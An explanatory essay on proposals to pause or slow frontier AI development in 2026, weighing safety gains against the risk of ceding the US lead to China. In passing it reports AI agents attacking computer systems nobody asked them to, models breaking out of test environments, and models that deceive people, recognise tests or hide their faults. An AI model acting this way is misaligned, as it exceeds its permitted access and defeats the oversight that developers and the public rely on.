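# Pausing frontier AI development: a route to a good future, or an advantage for whoever ignores the pause?

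## What a pause in frontier AI would be, and who is asking for one

A pause in frontier AI development would halt work on more capable AI models, either for a fixed period or until stated conditions are met. Campaigners and scientists have asked for one since at least 2023, mostly because they fear that companies will build AI models nobody can control. In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies made a milder request, for slower progress. President Donald Trump objected, mainly on the grounds that the United States may lose its advantage in AI if American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not.

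### The terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building the next ones. Only a few companies do this work, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI in the United States. A limit on frontier AI would not apply to the many programs that do only one job, such as forecasting the weather.

Companies train and run these models with compute, or computing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips. Compute matters to the politics of a pause because it is physical. Unlike an algorithm, which fits on a memory stick, the chips for a large training run fill buildings and use a great deal of electricity.

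Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI that outperforms the best human experts at almost every task. Whether it would be safe depends largely on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Alignment is hard partly because developers train a model on examples and rewards instead of writing its aims directly, then try to work out from its behaviour what it has learned. A model that behaves well in tests may behave differently elsewhere.

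The last term is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models, which then build better ones still. Suppose a company needs eight months to build its next model, and each new model halves the time needed for the one after. The models would take eight months, then four, then two, then one, and any number of them could be built in less than sixteen months in total. Real development would not speed up so regularly, because experiments take time and chips run short. But the idea worries people because, if anything like this happened, developers would have the least time to check their models just when those models were becoming most powerful.

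### From a short wait to a treaty

People who want to slow AI down want different things. The mildest proposal is a waiting period before a company may use a new frontier model to help build its successors. The company could still sell the model, and its researchers could keep working with older tools. In an invented example, a three-month wait before each step would stretch ten steps from about sixteen months to about forty-six. How much a real waiting period would achieve depends on how much of the building the models do.

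In a general slowdown, also called pacing, development continues at a deliberately limited speed, whether or not AI models are doing the research. Governments might, for example, limit how much compute goes into a training run, or require companies to get an outside tester's agreement before they train a larger model.

A fixed pause goes further still by barring everyone, for a stated time, from training a model more capable than a stated level. It is easy to explain and has an obvious end. Its weakness is that it ends on schedule whether or not anyone has solved the problem that prompted it.

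The strictest version of a pause is an indefinite halt under a treaty. Governments would forbid frontier AI development on their own territory, check that other governments were doing the same, and lift the ban only when agreed conditions were met.

Public argument often confuses how strict a limit is with how many parties it binds. A three-month waiting period that both the United States and China observed might delay superintelligence a good deal more than a ten-year halt by one company, which would probably do little because its competitors would carry on. The worry about giving an advantage to whoever ignores the rules is mainly about how many parties join. Strictness matters too, because a leader that kept a stricter limit alone would lose more of its lead, meaning the time a rival would need to reach the leader's present level of capability.

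### The calls for a pause, 2023 to 2026

The best-known early demand was for a fixed pause. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter whose signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for at least six months. They wanted the laboratories to spend the time on shared safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop quickly. No leading laboratory paused. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists behind modern AI, and Elon Musk, who announced the AI company xAI four months later.

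In October 2025 the same institute organised the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories ranged from Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. They called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. This was stricter than the 2023 demand because it had no end date, but narrower because it left existing models alone. Nobody can be sure beforehand which training run will produce a superintelligence, so any workable ban would probably have to halt development well before that point.

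Up to this point, the pressure came mostly from outside the companies. In early September 2026, an Anthropic employee resigned and publicly accused the industry's leaders of "gambling with our lives" (Murphy, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, 2026). On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argued that the industry had to increase its models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up.

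Amodei had not supported the 2023 letter. He thought a pause made little sense then, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, and he compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show the faults that researchers need to study. He now believes that even an extra year or two, if developers spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

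If more capable models always teach researchers more, this argument can always be used to delay a slowdown, and the models become more dangerous the longer it is delayed. The 2023 signatories could also reply that governments, at least, could have used the time to work on rules and treaties, which take years to negotiate.

Two things changed Amodei's mind. One was that AI progress had become drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI models were doing more of the work of building the next generation. The other was the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a large group of OpenAI's AI agents worked together to attack computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months, more capable models with the same degree of misalignment might be able to do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.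 This is one person's forecast, but he sees unreleased models and internal research that most outside forecasters do not.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's plan begins with each frontier developer giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), this would include offices, access badges and company laptops. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the alignment of both finished models and the training process. Amodei took the idea from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. He put this step first because a company's promise to go slowly is worth little unless outsiders can check it.

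The second step is for companies in democratic countries to coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competitors who agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law, so Amodei wrote that some forms of this coordination would need government support.

The next step is coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as it proves possible. According to ABC News, Amodei thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible agreement. It would be harder to agree that every country must test its models for dangerous abilities before release, perhaps through a global standards body. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be the hardest. He argued that each side would give up fairly little even then, since a country that goes from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" keeps most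 of its strategic advantage. He compared the limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers and left each side with its deterrent. The comparison assumes that both sides slow down together and that each can confirm the other has. Amodei called verification a serious challenge.

Altman, who heads OpenAI, and Musk backed the call on the day the essay appeared. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, also agreed. Altman called the embedded evaluators a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would follow. He welcomed federal safety standards and said OpenAI need not wait for a new law or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety.

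It was an unusual moment, but easy to read too much into. As ABC News pointed out, the companies could in theory slow down whenever they liked. They had not, because they were competing with each other, and Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading towards stock market flotations that might be the largest ever (OpenAI had postponed its own until at least the following year, while it continued its safety work). The only step Anthropic committed to taking on its own in September was letting evaluators in. That makes a slowdown easier to check, but a company can host evaluators and still train its next model as fast as before.

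### What the White House agreed to

The government responded on 29 September, when Trump and senior figures from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Musk, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Despite its name, the Accord therefore concerns AI models in general, including today's, and not ASI in particular.

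Much of the two-page text appears in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Companies that train and deploy frontier models commit themselves to four "layers of controls and audits":

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways;
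- an internal team with the power to check that those controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards and accepted that it might make sense to turn the measures into law over time.

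The clause about hacking came after Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed cases in which models under test reached systems beyond their test environments. Mascellino counted four such cases at Anthropic alone. The outside audit comes closest to Amodei's first step, but none of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop its next model, and the Accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. That seems about right if the Accord is judged as a response to people who had asked for slower progress. The Accord may still do some good as a safety measure, depending on how much the auditors get to see.

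### What Americans think of the pace

The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026 and published the results on 8 October. Of those surveyed, 64% said AI was developing too fast in the United States and 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), while 27% said the pace was "about right" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The margin of sampling error was plus or minus 2.9 percentage points, too small to put the majority in doubt. Majorities in both parties said "too fast", with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans giving that answer.

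This is weaker evidence for a pause than it looks. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might want a treaty, a few more rules, or just protection for their job. About eight in ten respondents rated protecting workers as extremely or very important. The interviews also took place within about two weeks of Amodei's essay, amid heavy news coverage, and finished the day before the Accord.

About eight in ten respondents thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China, and the parties differed more sharply on this. So competition with China, the argument Trump relies on, does not seem to be the public's first concern. It is less clear who would act on the public's priorities, since 39% of respondents trusted neither party to do a good job on AI.

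### Two answers

Amodei wants to slow frontier AI development but not to pause it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that developers could not build it safely. He wants legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a governed pace at the frontier. He also wants the United States to keep its export controls while it seeks an understanding with China on safety. His position combines parts of both main answers to whether a pause would lead to a good future.

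Supporters of a pause point out that developers cannot yet reliably make their models do what they intend, yet are giving those models more and more of the work of building the next ones. If this produces a misaligned superintelligence, there may be no second attempt, and it will hardly matter whether an American or a Chinese company built it. The American and Chinese governments therefore each have a selfish reason to stop, provided the other stops too. Frontier training needs so many specialised chips that each government should be able to check whether the other has stopped. Scientists could use the time to learn how to build a superintelligence safely, or to find out that they cannot.

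Critics answer that a pause would restrain only the developers who observe it, and those are likely to be the more careful ones. Everyone else would have months or years to catch up, secretly if necessary. Careful developers have time to work on safety because they are ahead, and they would lose that time if they gave up their lead. Superintelligence would still be built, but with fewer safeguards and by a government or company that had broken the pause or refused to join it. That government or company might then hold power that no one else could ever take back.

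## What the extra time could buy, and how much time each measure gives

Supporters and critics of a pause disagree about who would gain from it, but both assume that extra time would help the people who work on safety. How much it would help depends on how they use the time and how much of it they get. The measures Anthropic adopted in November 2026 would probably give them days or weeks.

### How delay is meant to reduce risk

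Each new generation of models may have abilities that defeat the safeguards designed for the last one. For example, a test that catches a deceptive model may miss a successor that recognises the test. Researchers have to find out what has changed, develop a remedy and check that it works, preferably before their company trains something more capable still. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes three abilities needed for this: developing new levels of capability safely (safety progress), tracking and forecasting the danger (risk evaluation), and holding development back when safety requires it (capability restraint). Restraint doesn't make any model safer by itself, but it gives researchers a chance to catch up.

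A pause should therefore be judged by how much safety work researchers finish before dangerous capabilities arrive, not by how long it lasts. Suppose researchers need a year to learn how to control models of a certain ability, and those models are eight months away. A four-month pause would give them enough time, but it would achieve nothing if the company moved them to other work during those months. If they found a way to do the research in eight months, they would not need the pause.

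The economic model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) likewise treats safety research as building a stock of knowledge that lowers the danger at every later level of capability. In this economic model, a company at full speed puts half its compute into making models more capable and 5% into safety. The company takes 18 months to get from a model that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. If it pauses capability research, it can continue safety research and keep adding to the stock of knowledge. Its supply of chips also keeps growing, which is one source of the overhang that critics of a pause worry about.

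A company can also build up the stock of safety research without slowing down. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers a company that moves compute from serving customers to extra safety research, and does much of that research early. This cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in one full-speed development scenario, and from 25% to 14% in another. The 75% and 25% are starting assumptions, not forecasts. For the same loss to customers, the best rule tested that also cut capability research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point. Slowing down added almost nothing in this case because the company was already devoting a lot of compute to safety.

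That result depends on the assumption that compute produces safety knowledge. If good ideas are scarcer than chips, or if people need months to understand what an experiment means, extra time will help more than the result suggests and extra compute will help less. AI models may eventually do most of the alignment research, which would ease the shortage of researchers, but as Carlsmith points out, how long they had to do it would still matter.

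### What the time would be for

Most of the proposed work is technical, including training methods for alignment, interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model) and better tests. Security matters too, because a thief who copies a model can remove its safeguards. The company's year of safety work would then protect only its own customers.

Governments would also need time to write laws, set up agencies and negotiate with each other. AI models can probably speed up some alignment research, but they cannot do much to speed up an election or a treaty negotiation, so the faster AI develops, the fewer decisions about it the public can make in advance.

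Researchers would need to check whether the extra time was helping. Fewer incidents would be encouraging but inconclusive, because a model that had learned to hide its faults would also cause fewer visible incidents. In a stricter test, one team trains a model with a secret aim and a second team tries to find it. If the second team succeeded more often each year, even as models became more capable, the research would be making progress. Before testing a new model, researchers could also publish predictions of how it would misbehave, then count how many came true.

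### Waiting periods and training delays

The most detailed estimates of how much time each measure gives come from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development and wants it to be much slower. In his second essay, Amodei proposed that governments impose a waiting period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which an agency could lengthen. He also committed Anthropic to a 14-day version as an experiment. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes both passages in full. The other measure is a six-week delay to one run of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data.

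Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimated the effect of each measure on two milestones: the full automation of AI research, when a model matches the best human AI researchers, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work. The figures are medians.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
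|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only an estimated two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

These numbers are smaller than the two and a half years that ten three-month waits added in the earlier invented example, because there every wait stopped all work. In practice researchers go on working with the previous model, and by the time they are allowed to use the new one, an even newer one is on its way. The delay to the second milestone is longer, probably because the models do more of the research by then, so working with an older one slows researchers more. The training delay adds the least time, presumably because researchers keep improving their methods while the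 run is on hold and then start it with better ones.

Häggström made a simpler estimate of the time gained from the 14-day period. He assumed that Anthropic would no longer be able to stop its models after six more generations, and that no progress would happen during the waits. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. He called these assumptions optimistic, and the AI Futures Project's estimate of about four weeks suggests that they were.

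Even the figures in the table depend on favourable assumptions. For the longer period, Lifland assumed that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement to a model. Amodei's proposal covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid some of the waiting by releasing many small upgrades. The medians come from wide distributions, so the true delay could be much shorter or longer, though a two-week wait seems unlikely to give anyone an extra year.

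### Caps on compute for AI research

A compute cap limits the share of a company's computing power that may go into making models more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give the example of a company that uses 64% of its compute for capability research and 19% to serve customers. Under their plan, capability research falls to about 19% and serving customers rises to 51%. Safety research and monitoring for misuse also get more compute. The company improves its models more slowly but can sell much more of its existing product.

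They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the period of rapid recursive self-improvement, by about a year, several times longer than a 60 to 90 day waiting period would. They still think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent AI systems from taking over, and want governments to use it to arrange something more durable.

The hard part is deciding what counts as capability research. Larsen and Dean include any computing that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. Otherwise a company could relabel half its research as safety work. But many methods that make a model follow instructions reliably also make it more useful, so a strict cap would hold back some of the alignment research that the delay was supposed to allow. Larsen and Dean concede that they have no crisp definition and that many cases are borderline.

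A cap slows development at once because it takes away chips that a company is already using. A waiting period does little at first and more later, as new models become better researchers than the ones they replace. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026, posting as elifland and romeo) judged caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and thought combining the two would be best if politically feasible. They also considered a freeze, under which companies may never use models above a chosen level of capability for AI research. A freeze would not expire after 60 or 90 days, but someone would have to choose the level and measure whether a model had reached it.

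Both rules apply whether or not a particular model is dangerous. The alternative is to let development continue until a model fails a safety test or its developer cannot show that it is safe. Amodei wants the government to be able to block the training or use of a model that presents an unacceptable risk. With this approach, little is lost if the models turn out to be safe, and companies have a reason to make them safe.

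Lifland supports giving the government that power but would not rely on it to set the pace, because risk assessment is so immature that officials would have to make contested judgement calls. An auditor can at least try to establish whether a company spent 15% of its compute on something, but well-informed people may disagree for months about whether a model is safe enough, with billions of dollars depending on the answer. At present, the cap seems better for getting a predictable delay, and the safety test for stopping a model that is plainly dangerous.

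### How quickly the time may be running out

Any of these delays would matter less if AI development were speeding up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

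The doubling is a rough estimate. The main measure, a combined benchmark score, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when the team included models from all developers. METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to messier work.

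Outsiders cannot check the rest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That reason, if sound, suggests the evidence was substantial.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling overall progress would require researchers to get about ten times as much done. Models improve partly because companies train them with more compute and partly because researchers find ways to get more out of the same compute. If only the researchers' part has accelerated, it must be going two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need chips for their experiments, and if experiments and labour matter equally, labour has to increase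 by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. New ideas also become harder to find as people use up the easy ones, which raises the estimate to about ten.

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, calls this estimate very uncertain. It is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report informally, though people can misjudge their own productivity. She worries more that the acceleration will compound, in which case a naive extrapolation would give superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, draws a similar conclusion and stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Unforeseen bottlenecks may still appear, and one year's trend is a weak basis for predicting the next year.

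METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold for automated research.

If models improve twice as fast and safety research does not, safety researchers have half as long to prepare for each new level of capability. A company would have to halve its speed to give them as long as they had in 2025. AI models help safety researchers too, so they probably lose less time than that. But the help may be uneven. METR's evidence is strongest for tasks with clear answers, and judging whether a model has the right aims is not such a task.

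### How much delay is enough

Amodei expects a great deal from an extra year or two. *Pacing will look great in most worlds* (Iyer, 2026) quotes him as seeing a "strong chance" of gaining at least that much time if each side slowed itself down and the United States also blocked theft and shipments of materials to China.

The AI Futures Project disagrees about how much work remains. Lifland writes that reducing the risks to a very low level would require many years of slowdown, and that nobody is just a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. He says this holds even if the companies use AI models to accelerate the research, as they plan to. His group would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. If negotiations failed and China's leaders were determined to race, it would restart development and go as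 slowly as it could without losing to them.

Häggström wants frontier AI development to stop completely. He compared Amodei's first essay to the plan of a driver who knows that the Grand Canyon is somewhere ahead in thick fog and slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. After the second essay, he decided that slowing only to 85 would have been a fairer comparison. The comparison fits if the danger is near and nobody can see it coming. It fits less well if researchers get some warning, for example from models that misbehave in small ways before any can misbehave in large ones. There have been such warnings in 2026, but they do not show that another will always come in time.

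The disagreement is about what kind of problem alignment is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes Amodei as believing that operational excellence and moderate caution will be enough. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's models. If that remains true of superintelligence, a year or two of careful engineering might be plenty. If researchers lack some basic understanding that nobody knows how to get, both "a year or two" and "many years" are little more than guesses. Neither figure seems to be based on a measured rate of safety progress.

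This uncertainty is a reason to prefer a delay that governments can extend. Carlsmith argues for "building the brakes", meaning that governments and companies should prepare ways to restrain development before they know how much restraint they will need. This preparation would sacrifice far less than a long pause, and it allows for the possibility that Amodei is right.

### Whether safety research needs frontier models

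Perhaps the most awkward objection for supporters of a pause is that it would deprive safety researchers of the models they need to study. In the 2023 essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that alignment research improves through feedback from experiments on the most capable models, and that a halt would leave researchers to theorise about systems they could not examine. Amodei had a similar reason for not supporting the 2023 letter.

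This argument has some merit, because a future model's exact design affects which safety methods will work on it, and researchers cannot test a method on a model that does not exist. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) expects safety work to go much faster once the real system is available, since researchers can then probe it, change it and use its abilities in their work.

During a pause on training more capable models, researchers could still study the ones companies already have. Those models can deceive people, recognise tests and attack computer systems, and researchers understand none of these behaviours well, so they could run useful experiments for some time. The objection that safety research needs newer models gets stronger as a pause goes on, because the easier discoveries come first and later work depends increasingly on guesses about models nobody has built.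 That makes it a decent argument against a thirty-year halt but a poor one against a one-year halt in 2027.

Belrose's argument also assumes that researchers can study the more capable model safely. If a model can break out of its test environment or persuade its testers to trust it, building it for study adds to the danger. Even if Belrose's assumptions hold, researchers need time to study each new model before its successor arrives, and they have little chance to finish if a company trains a better one every few months.

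### Bostrom's case for a short pause near the end

Most of the argument about safety leaves out the people who would die during a delay. Bostrom, a philosopher who helped to make the dangers of superintelligence a serious subject, thinks an aligned superintelligence could prevent most deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. By his figure, about 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million during each year of delay, though even a superintelligence would need some time to develop treatments and get them to patients.

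His paper asks what timing would be best for people who are alive now. It begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. People have about 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone. Launching then increases life expectancy if

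(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. With a more modest benefit, 60 years of remaining life instead of 40, the limit drops to about 33%. Bostrom does not offer 97% as a risk that anyone should accept. It shows how far a very large prize can outweigh a very large danger when average life expectancy is all that counts.

Waiting can be worthwhile if it makes the launch safer. In a simplified version, people face a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which matches 40 years of remaining life. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% today. If another year of safety work would cut it to 15%, a person who waits has a 97.5% chance of living to see the launch and an 85% chance of surviving it, or about 83% overall, compared with 80% from launching now. If the year would cut the risk only to 19%, the overall chance is 79%, so launching now is better. A long wait therefore makes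 sense only while safety research is making substantial progress.

In Bostrom's fuller calculations, the best delay is usually less than ten years. It is longest when safety research goes at a moderate pace, and shorter when research goes very fast, because the risk soon falls, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little. If the starting risk is extremely high and research achieves practically nothing, the best choice is never to launch. Caring less about the distant future generally lengthens the best delay, because most of the extra 1,400 years is far away, but can shorten it if life after superintelligence would be much better. Being reluctant to risk the life one already has also lengthens the delay. Giving priority to people who are old, ill or poor shortens it, since they have less time to wait.

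In Bostrom's model, the case for a pause is clearest after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they put it into wide use. He assumes that safety work goes very fast for the first weeks or months with the real system, fairly fast for about another year, and then more and more slowly, so for many starting risks the best pause is a few months to a few years. It can even be worth hurrying to reach that stage sooner. He also modelled a version in which nobody knows the risk and developers test the system repeatedly for safety, launching early if it keeps passing and waiting longer if it fails. The tests could usually identify a terrible system but not distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

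How long a delay is worthwhile depends heavily on whose lives count. Bostrom deliberately leaves out people who do not exist yet. If future generations also matter, human extinction would be far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, and he notes that much longer delays can then be worth it for a small reduction in risk. Many people also care about humanity's survival for reasons unrelated to their own life expectancy. They could refuse a gamble with a 50% chance of killing everybody and a 50% chance of living to 1,400 without miscalculating.

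People could also wait much longer for superintelligence if doctors found a way to slow ageing without it, because fewer people would die in the meantime. Bostrom says that even the firm prospect of such a breakthrough might justify a delay of decades, though he does not estimate how likely one is. A pause that left existing AI models available to medical researchers would preserve some chance of such a breakthrough, so it would lead to fewer deaths than a ban on all AI.

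Bostrom's preferred timing would be hard to carry out. Developers would have to race towards a superintelligence and then stop just before using it. At that point it would be most valuable to them, and they would have the most reason to fear that a rival was about to launch its own.

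## How a pause by one side can give away its lead

A company that fears a rival's launch has a reason to keep going even if it would rather stop. For this reason, critics of a pause mainly argue that careful developers who observed it would lose their lead to careless ones who did not. Leavy (2026) made this argument against Amodei's September proposal in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, although Amodei had asked only for a slower pace.

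The argument's strength depends on how long the lead is, how fast the rival would catch up, and how much worse things would go if the rival built more advanced AI first. Researchers can measure the lead at least roughly, though their results disagree. Estimates of the other two factors rest mostly on judgement.

### How far ahead American models are

The most careful public measurement of the US lead comes from CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier.

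CAISI treated AI models like students sitting an exam. It combined the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. From these it estimated an ability *θ* for each model and a difficulty *δ* for each question, assuming that the probability of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *δ*)).

A model has an even chance of answering a question correctly when the question's difficulty equals the model's ability. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier.

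DeepSeek's own test results suggested a gap of only two months. CAISI's figure differs mainly because it used different tests. On one set of competition mathematics problems, V4 scored 97% and the best American model in the comparison scored 100%. On a private test in which models rewrite software in a different programming language, the scores were 44% and 78%. CAISI's figure seems more reliable because it chose its tests before it saw the results, and developers cannot tune a model to questions they have never seen. CAISI is part of the US government, which is one side in the race, but DeepSeek also acknowledges a gap. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes that the company's technical paper put V4 three to six months behind, and cites other estimates of about seven months.

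Later in the year, some measurements showed the gap shrinking and others showed it growing. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, put the performance gap at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous twelve months, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, reported a gap of about 3%. But Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reports that on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by 4 points in January and by 18 on 8 December, when no Chinese model was in the top ten.

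Part of that growth comes from a new version of the index, which gives more weight to unpublished questions and to long tasks that a model carries out as an agent. Chinese models do worse on both. Real progress also explains some of it, since in little more than a month the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1. Small percentage gaps can also mislead, because a test can hardly separate two models that both answer nearly every question.

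Harder tasks show the gap between Chinese and American models more clearly. Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July, on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, while the most capable American models reached between 28 and 29. Kimi K3 still completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so it was not harmless despite being well behind on average.

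*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Eight months is a reasonable working figure, though it describes released models. Nobody outside the companies can say how far apart the unreleased ones are.

### Why the gap in chips is larger than the gap in models

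The United States is much further ahead in compute. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, cites an analysis in which the Chinese chipmaker Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites a study's estimate that, with tighter export controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Huxiu repeats an estimate that a leading American AI company has over 36 times as much as DeepSeek. These ratios compare different things (chipmakers, countries and single companies), but the American side is ahead in all of them.

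Chinese companies trail by only eight months despite having so few chips. Anthropic says this is because they smuggle in American chips, rent others in data centres abroad, and practise distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing off these routes. This forecast deserves some caution, because Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies and has long lobbied for export controls. But if Chinese companies learn a lot from American models, as Anthropic claims, a pause by American companies would slow them down somewhat too.

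### How quickly a pause uses up a lead

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the leader is eight months ahead and that both sides have been moving at the same speed. The leader stops. If the rival continues at full speed, it catches up in eight months. If it continues at 70% of its former speed because it has less to copy, it needs

8 / 0.7 ≈ 11.4 months.

A six-month pause would cut the leader's lead by 4.2 months, to 3.8 months. If the leader instead slowed to half speed, and this slowed the rival to 85% of its former speed, the lead would last almost 23 months.

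Mild proposals would leave American companies most of their lead even if only they complied. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, for example, is estimated to delay them by about two months. Larsen and Dean's compute cap would delay them by about a year, which would use up the whole lead if China ignored the cap.

Nobody has measured the 70%, and the real figure would probably change during the pause. The rival might close most of the gap quickly by copying the leader's last released models, then take much longer to pull ahead as it ran out of things to copy. But it might speed up if its own models were becoming good at AI research. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that the American lead was growing in the spring because American companies were using AI to build their next models. A one-sided pause would give up that advantage as it was starting to matter.

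A leader that paused would keep its chips, so in an ordinary technology race it could fall behind and retake the lead later. Critics fear that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, would make catching up impossible, because a rival that was a few months ahead when that process began might stay ahead for good.

### A model of teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice*, a paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman first published in 2013, uses game theory to show why teams racing to develop AI might neglect safety even though they all fear a disaster.

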